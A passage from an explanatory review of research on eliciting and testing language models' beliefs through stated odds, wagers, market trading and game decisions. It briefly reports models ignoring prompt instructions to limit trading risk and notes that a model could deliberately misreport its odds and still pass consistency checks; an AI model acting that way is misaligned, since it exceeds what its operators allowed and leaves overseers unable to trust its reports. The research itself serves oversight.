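Because the models had a fresh $100 for every match and won or lost in proportion to the stake, the payoff rule doesn't explain any stake between nothing and $100. The Kelly rule doesn't explain it well either. One model gave Brazil a 55% chance of beating Norway and staked $40 on Brazil. If that were a Kelly bet out of $100, the price of Brazil would have to be 25%, because 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.55. The same model called Brazil a heavy favorite, so the market price was surely much higher. (Norway won 2–1.)

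Ding and colleagues describe Grok's betting as Kelly-like because its stakes rose with its confidence. But a Kelly bettor stakes more when its probability is further above the price, and this gap had a correlation of only 0.13 with Grok's stakes. Grok seems to have used its stakes as a second way to state its confidence. It also bet on every match, which made little sense given its forecasts. All four models' probabilities followed the market's almost exactly, and the bookmakers' margin was about 5%, so a bettor who agrees with the market expects to lose about 5 cents of every dollar.

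Claude staked less as its confidence rose because it put more money on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced. That is a reasonable way to bet, but it would mislead an observer who took a large stake as a sign of a likely win. Claude had the best Brier score of the four models, though only by 0.0001, and was the only one to lose money.

The returns are little evidence of anyone's skill, because favorites won more often than their odds implied. Staking $100 on the favorite in every match would have earned $1,041, a return of 10%. Claude's approach might have done better in another tournament.

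### Trading on prediction markets

Other researchers have let models trade on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six leading models real money to trade for 57 days from January to March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi, but the same group lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket. Such losses might come from bad forecasts, bad betting or trading costs. In backtests for *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a trading agent built on the small model GPT-4.1-nano lost more than one that traded at random, mainly because it traded much more.

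*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of betting by replaying stored forecasts under five staking rules. Betting $10 on every contract that was underpriced according to the forecasts lost 10.7%. Staking in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%, because the biggest gaps often came from the worst forecasts. The paper's own system filtered the trades, staked a quarter of the Kelly amount and gained 15.9%. Flat $10 stakes on the same 42 trades lost 4.7%. The 20-point difference came from the bet sizes alone, so a model's profit is a poor guide to the quality of its beliefs. With only 42 trades, the 15.9% gain is weak evidence for the system, but the forecasts were certainly poor. Their Brier score was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for everything would have scored.

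In some market studies, a formula sets the model's stake. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) puts $1 on whichever side has the higher ratio of forecast to price. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates ten traders whose stakes equal their wealth times the gap between their stated confidence and the price, up to a limit. These bets show how much money the stated odds would make, but not whether the model would act on those odds if it placed its own bets.

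Anyone who wants to make money may still do better with an outside rule than with the model's own judgment. Wang and colleagues report that the models trading in *Prediction Arena* often ignored the prompt's advice to limit risk, and that only limits built into the software worked. This also matters for measurement, because a model told to follow the Kelly rule may not do so.

### Stakes that decide how much a forecast counts

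Wagers can also help combine several models' forecasts. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which each model submits a probability and a stake, and the pooled forecast is the average of the probabilities, weighted by stake. An older design pays each participant its stake times the amount by which its score beats the average. Because the payoff is proportional to the stake, the best stake is again all or nothing, and it shows only which models' expected scores are above the average.

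Luo and colleagues add a fee that grows with the square of the stake. A model with stake w receives

w(s − b) − cw²,

where s is its score under a proper scoring rule, b is a score based on the other models' forecasts and c is a constant that the operator sets. If the model expects to beat the others by A points on average, its expected payoff is wA − cw². The slope of this is A − 2cw, which is zero at w = A/(2c), so the best stake is proportional to the expected advantage. A model that expects no advantage should stake nothing. Reporting its true probability is best whatever the stake, because its report affects only s.

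Even so, the stake measures how far a model expects to outscore the others, not how likely it thinks Yes is. For example, suppose the quadratic scoring rule from earlier is used with c set to 0.5, and the other models' pooled forecast of Yes is 80%. A model that thinks the chance is 50% expects a score of 0.75 for itself and 0.66 for the pool, so it stakes 0.09. A model that also thinks the chance is 80% expects no advantage and stakes nothing, even though it is more certain of the outcome.

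In their experiments, Luo and colleagues trained a small neural network to set the stakes for each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the language models didn't choose their own stakes either. The network read the model's internal activations and learned from past payouts how much to stake. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered questions about biomedical research, and only one copy saw the relevant abstract. The pooled forecast was right 71.7% of the time with equal weights, 79.2% when each copy's weight depended on its confidence, and 87.0% with the learned stakes. A copy that always saw the abstract was right 87.6% of the time, so pooling with the learned stakes was almost as accurate as knowing which copy to trust.

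The learned stakes helped most where confidence was misleading. In a synthetic forecasting task, extra evidence often moved the informed model toward 50%, so it became less confident as its forecast improved. Weighting by confidence did worse than equal weights there, and the learned stakes did far better than either. The benefit was smaller when four different models answered ordinary questions. On medical exam questions, accuracy was 81.2% with the learned stakes, compared with 76.5% with equal weights and 79.8% for the best single model. On MMLU, the pooled forecast reached 86.8%, slightly below the 87.2% of one of the models alone.

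These stakes are closer to a win probability than a bet on a quiz answer is, because a contestant's chance of winning also depends on how it compares with its rivals. But the networks learned from many settled questions of the same kind, and a model facing a new opponent usually has no such record. Luo and colleagues leave to future work whether a model could judge its advantage by thinking alone.

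### Bets on the bettor

The wagering prompt in *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, has each model answer a question and then stake 1 to 10 points on its answer. The model gains the stake if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong. To maximize its expected points, a model should stake 10 if it thinks its answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and 1 if less. A model that stakes 6 isn't following this strategy, and is probably using the stake as a confidence scale.

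Another *MIRROR* prompt gives 3 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for skipping the question. Answering earns more points on average when 3p − (1 − p) > 1, which means p > 0.5, the same threshold as in the bet. A model that stakes 10 points on an answer under one prompt and skips the same question under the other can't be maximizing its average points under both with the same belief.

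Betting on an answer still differs from betting on a win, because an opponent can't make a correct answer wrong. Neither these experiments nor Prasad and Nguyen's debates had a model stake something on winning its own contest for a stated payoff.

The sum-to-one check could also be run with wagers, using debates between copies of a model. An experimenter could give each copy $100, let it bet on either side at even odds, and tell it to follow the Kelly rule. If both copies staked $30 on themselves, their stakes would imply a win probability of 65% each, or 130% in total. Over many debates, the implied probabilities should average 50%. The copies must be free to bet on their opponent, because otherwise a copy that expected to lose would stake nothing, and the experimenter would infer a 50% chance of winning when the copy's estimate might be 20%. This would push the average above 50% even for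 a perfectly calibrated model.

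## Whether the measures agree with one another

The hypothetical model in the first section stated a 73% chance of winning, bet as though its chance were 65% and fought as though it were 62%. Those numbers could be rough measures of one belief, or they could come from separate habits that happen to produce similar numbers. Telling which is true requires many contests and a standard for how the numbers would relate if a single belief produced them.

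In a blog post about language models and belief, Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a standard for attributing beliefs to an agent. He imagines a range of agents, and at one end is an agent whose response to one situation gives no clue to its response to another, so attributing beliefs to it is useless. At the other end, an agent weighs probabilities and payoffs so exactly that a few quantities predict everything it does. He adds that the behavior must also follow the pattern a belief would produce, so that, for example, a contestant with better odds fights more often.

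Choices alone don't identify a belief, because they also depend on preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), another paper from Yamin's group, makes this point about decisions in general. In the invented contest, the prize is 100, fighting costs 20 and the opponent offers 40. A model that turns down the 40 to fight may give itself a 70% chance of winning and value the prize at 100, for an expected net gain of 50. It may instead give itself a 50% chance and value winning at 130 because it likes to win, for an expected net gain of 45. Researchers can either state the payoffs and assume that the model adopts them, or look for patterns that would appear whatever the model's preferences.

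### Two conditions for a stated belief

Yamin and colleagues ask a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in another. They then test whether a roughly rational agent that believed the stated probability could have made those decisions. The agent may be averse to risk, make random mistakes or lean toward a default option, and it may have any preferences that depend only on the action and the outcome.

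Under the sufficiency condition, an observer who knows the model's stated probability learns nothing more about the outcome from its action. Suppose a model states 60% before each of 200 contests, fights 100 of them and settles the other 100. To find out how the settled contests would have gone, the experimenter has another copy of the model play them. If the model wins 60 of the contests it fought and the copy wins 60 of the ones it settled, the model meets the condition. If the numbers are 75 and 45, the model's choices reflected information about the contests that its stated odds did not.

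A roughly rational agent can't produce the 75 and 45, because whatever it knows about the outcome affects its choice only through its win probability. If it rates two contests at 60% but fights one and settles the other, the difference is due to chance, not to who would win. The experimenter has to keep the prize, cost and offer the same throughout, since otherwise the model could have good reasons to fight one 60% contest and settle another.

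A model's stated odds can agree with its actions even if the model is overconfident. If it always added 20 points to its true estimate, for example, its stated odds would still separate the contests in the same way. It is therefore still necessary to check that two contestants' odds add up to 100%.

The monotonicity condition requires the rate of each choice to move in one direction as the stated probability rises. With only two options, a model that fights 20% of the time when it states 40%, and 70% of the time when it states 60%, should fight at least 70% of the time when it states 80%. A third option, such as postponing the contest, complicates the condition.

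| Stated odds | Settles | Postpones | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Postponing becomes more common and then less common, which is not a violation because postponing lies between settling and fighting. If settling counts as 0, postponing as 0.5 and fighting as 1, the average rises from 0.20 to 0.40 to 0.75. Yamin and colleagues' test searches for values that make the average rise in this way, and a model fails if none exist.

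A test needs both conditions. A model that stated random odds and flipped a coin to decide would satisfy sufficiency, because a coin flip carries no information about the winner. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model's stated odds and choices satisfy both conditions exactly when some roughly rational agent who believed those odds could have produced the same data. They point out that a sophisticated model could still pass while misreporting on purpose. For example, a contestant could always inflate its odds by the same amount to scare opponents.

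### Stated odds and decisions about patients

The researchers applied the conditions to four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used 200 cases of each, asked about every case five times, and let the model diagnose the problem, rule it out or defer. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model.

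A statistical test rejected sufficiency in all 16 combinations of model and problem. To measure how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained a simple predictor of whether the patient had the condition, first using only the stated probability and then adding the model's decision. If the stated probability were sufficient, adding the decision wouldn't reduce the predictor's error.

| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the decision |
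|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The averages for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are not clearly different from zero. The reduction also varied widely between problems, averaging 2.1% for fever and 16.3% for heart disease, where it reached 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1. So a model's reports may reflect its beliefs well in one kind of case and leave out a good deal in another, and passing a test on debates wouldn't guarantee passing one on negotiations.

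The models did better on monotonicity. Choices moved strictly with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations, and six more were compatible with a weaker version that lets choices stay level but not move backward. Only Llama on the fever cases clearly violated monotonicity, and by a small margin.

Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities to match the true frequencies, using a method that never reverses their order. This didn't restore sufficiency, and in many cases the dependence between decision and outcome grew. Recalibration only relabels the reports and sometimes merges neighboring ones, so it can't add information.

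Noise may explain some of the information missing from the stated probabilities. Repeated answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's underlying belief is 60%, but it writes 50% in one conversation and 70% in the next. Its decision then provides more evidence about that belief, so it will help predict the outcome even if the model isn't deliberately withholding anything. Averaging several reports before running the test would show how much of the violation is due to noise.

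In the same study, Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities with and without a statement that squared error would determine their score. Sun and colleagues' tests of existing models on synthetic problems lacked this comparison because every request for a probability described a scoring rule. For both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, the answers with and without the statement differed by 7 to 11 points, about as much as when the plain question was repeated. Llama's answers differed by 22 points, more than twice its ordinary variation. The rule therefore had little visible effect on the stronger models' reports. It changed the reports of Llama, the weakest model, but there was no sign that it made them more honest.

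A model's probabilities should also agree with one another. If a model assigns equal probability to facing a strong or a weak opponent, and gives itself a 30% chance against a strong one and 80% against a weak one, its overall chance of winning should be 55%. Yamin and colleagues tested this kind of consistency on medical cases by withholding a fact about the patient, such as an age group, and comparing the model's overall probability with the average over the possible values. The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor. Those whose decisions best fitted their stated odds were not necessarily more consistent, so this check can't replace testing a model's choices.

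### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder treat every output, including the stated probability, as a noisy reading of one hidden number. They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a person's profile from a US health survey and judged whether they had chronic kidney disease. In the scientific domain, it read about a survey experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average response.

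The third domain was Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly werewolves before the werewolves eliminate them. The cases came from games between frontier language models. The tested model read everything one non-werewolf player had seen up to some point in the game, then judged whether another named player was a werewolf.

Each case came with 16 prompts. In three of them, the model had to give a probability judgment as a number from 0 to 1, one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. In the other 13, it had to make a decision. One of these was a plain decision, such as whether to vote to eliminate the player if this were the final vote. The remaining 12 presented four decision thresholds in three ways each.

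At the highest threshold, the prompt in the first version tells the model to vote against the player if the probability p that the player is a werewolf is at least 33.3%. In the second, sparing a werewolf is twice as bad as eliminating a villager. The expected loss is 2p from sparing the player and 1 − p from voting, so voting is better when 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3. In the third, a bet gains 2 points if the player is a werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise. Its expected gain is positive when 2p − (1 − p) > 0, which again means p > 1/3. Raising the 2 to 4, 9 or 19 lowers the threshold to 20%, 10% or 5%.

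No prompt in the study stated a threshold above a third, which is low for a contest. In the invented contest, fighting costs 20, so the threshold is 20% even when the offer is nothing, and 60% when the offer is 40. Models may handle thresholds above a third differently.

### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder's statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The stated probability varies around z, which ties z to the probability scale. The chance that the language model acts in response to decision prompt j follows the formula

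logit Pr(act) = α_j + β_j × logit(z),

where logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]. This converts a probability to log odds, so 50% becomes 0, 67% becomes 0.69 and 33% becomes −0.69. The number β_j, which must be positive, measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and α_j moves the switch point. The language model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j.

For example, with α = 2.77 and β = 4, the switch point is z = 1/3. The model acts 94% of the time when its belief is 50%, and 6% of the time when it is 20%. With α = 0.69 and β = 1, the switch point is the same, but the model acts 67% of the time at a belief of 50% and 33% of the time at 20%. In the fitted results, the weaker models' choices depended only loosely on z, as in the second example, while the stronger models came closer to switching sharply at a threshold.

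Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to most of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each test case, they estimated z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. If the judgments and decisions were unrelated, these predictions would be no better than guessing. They measured success mainly by concordance, which extends AUROC to outputs with more than two possible values. As with AUROC, guessing scores 0.5.

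The most capable models had a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one should have helped if a model had one belief for stating odds and another for betting, but it made almost no difference for any model in any domain.

The weaker models' results also leave out cases in which a model did not give readable answers to all 16 prompts. Llama 3.1 70B lost 37% of its Werewolf cases this way, and Gemma 3 4B lost 19%. If the lost cases were the confusing ones, these models were even less consistent than their scores suggest.

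An observer usually can't ask 16 questions before every decision, so it matters how well a single question predicts a model's choices. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the stated number alone with predictions from all the other responses, counting only the concordance above 0.5. If the other responses give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated number gives 0.87, the stated number recovers 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For the best models, it recovered over 90%. For weak models, it recovered considerably less, and the other responses also predicted their choices poorly.

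They also applied Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency condition to z. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% of the outcome's overall frequency. But they estimated z from all the responses, including the decision under test, which makes the condition easier to satisfy than when the observer has only a stated probability.

### When a decision becomes a bet

Even if one number ranks a model's decisions well, the model may use a different scale for different kinds of prompt. Smolin and Wilder checked this by comparing each fitted switch point with the threshold in the prompt. Of the three models they display, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, switched closest to the threshold, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B.

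Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. Suppose such a model assigns a 40% probability to a player being a werewolf. It votes to eliminate the player under a 33.3% threshold but refuses a bet at 2:1 odds, which breaks even at the same probability, because it accepts such bets only at 45% or above. An observer who assumed the model was maximizing its points would conclude from the refusal that its probability was below 33.3%. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a risk-averse agent would do the same. Whether or not risk aversion is the cause, a weak model's wagers can make it look less confident than its other decisions do.

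Smolin and Wilder ran a stricter test of whether a model uses one scale throughout. They built the prompt's threshold into the formula, fitted it on two of the three framings, and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with domains, fitting on two and predicting the third. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. The weaker models' decisions became much harder to predict than when they fitted each framing separately. These models seem to have something like a degree of belief, but an observer has to learn how it translates into each type of choice.

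One exception is Werewolf, the only domain in which players try to deceive each other. When the researchers estimated z from the probability judgments alone and predicted a domain they had not used to fit the formula, the predictions explained less of the variance for Werewolf than for the other two domains. An observer who learned a model's habits on medical cases should therefore expect to predict its behavior in a contest less accurately.

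### Two lines of reasoning about the same case

Current models often reason before they answer, and the reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain without naming a number. They then asked for a probability five separate times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variance in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

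Suppose a model's stated odds for one contest have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the answers of two fresh copies then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, which falls to 10 if both copies continue from the same reasoning. Some of the apparent disagreement between stated odds and decisions therefore arises because researchers collect them in separate conversations, where the model has reasoned differently.

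The researchers tested all 16 prompts, using 20 pieces of reasoning for each. Responses that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than responses that followed different reasoning did, sometimes by a large margin. Responses that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value in most cases, so copies of a model share part of their belief.

An observer who wants to predict a particular decision should ask for odds after the model has reasoned about that contest. Asking a fresh copy avoids changing the decision, but it measures what the model would typically believe, not what it believes after that reasoning. Wilder raises a related problem about personas, the characters that a prompt can lead a model to play. If a model plays a bold advocate in one conversation and a cautious analyst in another, the two may state different odds, and it is unclear whether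 to treat these as one inconsistent set of beliefs or two consistent ones. In a debate, the advocate's odds are the relevant ones, because the advocate decides whether to settle.

### Reported beliefs and switch points

Sun and colleagues' experiments with nine decision thresholds, described in the second section, also let us compare a model's stated probability with the belief implied by its switch point. The researchers asked for the stated probability under the quadratic scoring rule, which is equivalent to a mixture of such threshold decisions, so the two should match for a rational agent.

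The comparison is possible only when the nine decisions switch at most once, and in the right direction. The table gives the share of cases that met this condition, by the number of yes-or-no features in the case.

| Model and reasoning setting | No features | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
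| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85.3% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4, thinking | 100% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71.4% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |

Even 44.5% is far above the 2% or so expected from random answers, since only 10 of the 512 possible sequences of nine yes-or-no decisions are consistent. The comparison leaves out every case in which a model contradicted itself, so it covers the weaker models only where they were consistent.

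Among the consistent cases, the two beliefs agreed closely for the three settings at the top of the table. They agreed less well for GPT-5.5 without reasoning, Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6, even on problems with few features. In most settings, both measures became more erratic as the number of features grew.

Reasoning improved the models' choices much more than their stated probabilities. With three features, acting on GPT-5.5's stated probabilities would have produced an average loss of 0.007 without reasoning and 0.005 with medium reasoning, where 1 is the worst possible loss. Its actual choices added 0.022 to that loss without reasoning and nothing with medium reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the added loss was 0.051 without reasoning and 0.003 with medium reasoning. A model that doesn't reason first may therefore state sensible odds but not act on them.

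Training can also change how often a model's decisions match its stated probabilities. When Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for good decisions about hail warnings, the loss from its decisions fell by 0.184, but the loss from its stated probabilities fell by only 0.020. Its decisions then matched its stated probabilities less often, by about 12 percentage points. On clinical notes, the same kind of training made them match more often, by about 18 points. A model that learns through practice when to settle and when to fight could therefore end up with stated odds that no longer explain its choices.

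### Why an earlier study found contradictory bets

These results seem to conflict with those of Pal and colleagues, whose models often bet against their own probabilities on Metaculus questions. Several differences between the two sets of experiments probably explain much of the conflict.

The earlier study used older models, and neither study tested the other's strongest models. Smolin and Wilder found that consistency rises with general capability, so weaker results from older models fit their trend. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because the strongest of Pal and colleagues' models bet correctly on a coin with a known probability and were still inconsistent on real questions.

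The bets also came with different information. Smolin and Wilder's study used the same four odds for every case, so an offer of 2:1 gave no information about whether a particular player was a werewolf. On Metaculus, the market price was itself a forecast of the event, and seeing it may have changed the model's belief.

The studies also differ in whether they test the exact scale of a model's probabilities or only their ranking. Pal and colleagues counted a bet as a contradiction whenever it fell on the wrong side of the market price. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis fits a separate switch point for each prompt, so the model that bets only above 45% when it should bet above 33.3% counts as perfectly predictable. Its refusal to bet at 40% would be a contradiction under Pal and colleagues' rule but not an error under Smolin and Wilder's.

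Small differences in a stated probability matter most when the model's belief is close to the price. Suppose a model's belief averages 65% across conversations, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the price is 60%, a stated probability from one conversation and a bet from another will fall on the same side of the price only 57% of the time. If the price is 45%, they will agree 96% of the time. Random variation of this kind can't push agreement below 50%, but the GPT models bet against their elicited beliefs more than half the time. Something systematic must have affected those bets, such as a reaction to the price or a preference for one side.

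An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving a current model the same bets twice, with the odds described once as a market price and once as random numbers. If contradictions appeared only with the market price, the model would be responding to the crowd's forecast. If they appeared both times, the model would have trouble betting on its own beliefs.

### Measures that nobody has compared

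All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's outputs are written answers, so their study can't show whether token probabilities reflect the same belief. Yamin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also used only written answers. One reason may be that most deployed models don't expose their token probabilities (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*). But seven of Smolin and Wilder's nine models have public weights, so researchers could add the probability of "Yes" as a seventeenth output. The formula with α and β would suit this output well because it has the same form as Platt scaling, the correction described in the section on token probabilities.

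Some evidence suggests that the measures may differ. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence and calibrated token probabilities with a model's later choice to answer a question or abstain. In four models that don't reason first, stated confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted the choice about as well as would be expected from how well they predicted correctness. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness.

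Kumaran's evidence suggests another explanation for the close fit between stated odds and decisions. If a stated number mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit, it will predict the model's decisions well even if it is a poor estimate of the outcome. A model that states an 80% chance of winning may then be ready to fight without good grounds to expect a win. The evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, though, and contests might differ.

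None of these studies asked a model for its own chance of winning. The Werewolf prompts come closest, but the tested model reads a record of a game that others played and judges another player's role. It has no speeches of its own to overrate and no side to defend, whereas Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had both when they overstated their chances of winning.

An experimenter could use the same records for a closer test by showing a model a game from a villager's seat, asking for the chance that the villagers will win, and offering bets and settlements on that result. Another copy would see the game from a werewolf's seat and get the same questions about the werewolves. One team wins each game, so the two copies' average odds should add up to 100%. The sixteen-prompt method would show whether their bets and decisions imply the same excess over 100% as their stated odds. Because the games are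 already over, though, the model would still be forecasting a result that its own play can't change.

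## Choosing to fight or concede against an opponent

When a model is itself a contestant, an observer can infer how likely it thinks it is to win from the offers it accepts and refuses. The calculation is short, but it assumes that the model's choice depends only on its perceived odds and the stated payoffs. Experiments with poker and simulated crises give several reasons to doubt this assumption.

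### Finding the switch point

At the switch point x, the model's win probability p equals the fight threshold from the first section. With a prize V and a cost of fighting c, this means

x = pV − c, which gives p = (x + c)/V.

To find the switch point, an experimenter repeats the choice at several offers, each time in a new conversation. The invented contest from the first section has a prize of 100 and a cost of 20. If the model fights in 12 of 20 conversations when the offer is 40 and in 7 of 20 when it is 45, a straight line between the two fight rates crosses one half at an offer of 42. The revealed belief is then (42 + 20)/100 = 62%.

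The experimenter should choose the offers at random and tell the model so, because an opponent's offer is evidence of how likely the opponent thinks it is to win. An opponent that offers 90 and keeps 10 must think its chance of winning is below 30%, since otherwise it would expect more than 10 from fighting. A model that sees such an offer has good reason to raise its estimate of its own chance, so the offer would change the belief it is supposed to measure.

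The formula also assumes that the model adopts the stated payoffs. But the model may enjoy winning enough to value a win at w points more than the prize, and dislike fighting as much as losing r points. Its switch point is then x = p(V + w) − c − r. Raising the prize by 100 raises this switch point by 100p, whatever w and r are. A model that switches at 42 when the prize is 100 and at 92 when it is 200 therefore has a win probability of 50%. The simple formula would give 62% for the smaller prize and 56% for the larger one, and the disagreement is a sign that something besides the odds affects the choice. This method works only if the model plays equally well for both prizes and values points in proportion to their number.

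### When no settlement is possible

Now give both sides a say. Side 1 believes it will win with probability p₁ and pays c₁ to fight, so it won't accept less than p₁V − c₁. Side 2 won't accept less than p₂V − c₂. They can't divide the prize if these two minimums add up to more than V, which happens when

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)V > c₁ + c₂.

Two opponents can't agree on a split when their combined overconfidence is worth more than they would save by not fighting. Suppose each gives itself a 73% chance of winning a prize of 100 points, and each loses 20 points by fighting. Their overconfidence is worth 46 points, but they would save only 40. Each wants at least 53 points to avoid the fight, so no split of the 100 points satisfies both.

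The table applies this to a contest between two copies of the invented model, using each of its four measures in turn.

| Measure | Win probability each side claims | Least each side accepts | Shares for side 1 that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | 73% | 53 | none |
| Wager | 65% | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| Revealed belief | 62% | 42 | 42 to 58 |
| Token probability | 55% | 35 | 35 to 65 |

An observer would expect a fight based on the stated odds, but would expect a deal to be possible based on any other measure.

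The argument comes from the study of war. Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. In his example, two sides bargain over $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If both think their chances are even, each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had already argued that wars usually begin when countries disagree about their relative strength, and economists such as William Landes and Richard Posner applied similar reasoning to lawsuits that go to trial.

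Fearon's contribution was to ask why rational opponents would stay so optimistic. Two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement requires private information and a reason not to share it honestly, such as hope of a better deal. Copies of one model that have read nearly the same transcript have little private information, so if their win probabilities add up to far more than 100%, error is the more likely explanation. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates between copies, the average ratings would have left room for a settlement in the invented contest after the opening speeches (an excess worth 28) but not after the closing speeches (an excess worth 50). Nobody offered the debaters a settlement, so it is unknown whether they would have refused one.

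### Calling and folding in poker

A poker player facing a bet can fold, which gives up the pot, or call, which means matching the bet to stay in. If the pot holds 50 and calling costs 10, a player with win probability p gains 60p − 10 on average by calling and 0 by folding, so calling is better when p is above 10/60, or 16.7%. Players refer to this threshold as the pot odds and to a hand's average share of the pot as its equity.

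Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write down its equity, the pot odds, the rule it was following and its decision before each action. In 68.8% of decisions, its stated equity was within 15 percentage points of a computer simulation's. In 218 cases, the model had reasonable inputs and the right rule but announced a decision that didn't follow from them, and 99.5% of those decisions were more cautious than the rule. In one, it stated an equity of 42% against pot odds of 16.7%. Under its rule it should have raised, but it called instead because it thought the hand had "marginal strength".

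An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and nearly all the remaining ones were still too cautious. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason before answering, made such errors much less often. They accounted for 8% of its mistakes that Wang could classify, compared with a third of Haiku's.

These results are weaker evidence about conceding than they look. The 99.5% counts every case in which the model called, checked or folded when its rule required a raise, and a player who calls hasn't conceded. The rule was also crude, requiring a raise whenever equity was more than 5 points above the pot odds. With two players left, a hand that wins 25% of the time loses, on average, half of every extra chip the opponent matches, yet the rule requires a raise with that hand when the pot odds are 16.7%, so some of Haiku's caution may have been sound.

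In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), a model correctly identified its hand as a weak one that a lucky card could turn into a straight, and it mostly folded. A program that calculates near-optimal play never folded that hand. Simple pot odds can favor folding there, but they ignore the larger pot that the player could win after a good card. In any contest with later rounds, inferring a belief from a call or a fold would therefore give the wrong result unless the formula included the value of continuing.

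Because Haiku wrote its equity and its decision in the same response, stating the equity could have influenced the decision. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) used separate requests for moves and beliefs. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five games of hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. At each decision the model chose a move, and a separate request asked what it believed the opponent was hiding. Such a belief can imply a win probability. In Kuhn poker, two players get one card each from a deck of three, and the higher card wins. If a player holds the middle card and believes there is a 70% chance that the opponent holds the high one, the implied chance of winning is 30%. If the pot holds 3 and calling costs 1, the player needs a 25% chance of winning to break even, so the player should call.

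The models picked a move that was best given their own stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where good play requires different moves in different situations, the model's move never depended on the situation, so there was no switch point from which to infer a belief. Kingston and colleagues point out that the two requests described the opponent differently, so a mismatch may mean that the model acted on a belief it didn't report.

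Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such unreported beliefs in somewhat larger open models. They trained probes on the models' internal activations to predict hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. But the models didn't play consistently better when the prompt gave them those beliefs, which means that much of their difficulty was in choosing a good move based on a belief.

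### Backing down in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and rated its own forecasting ability. It then predicted the opponent's next move with high, medium or low confidence, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Payne didn't record any model's chance of winning, so the results can't show how win probability relates to the decision to back down.

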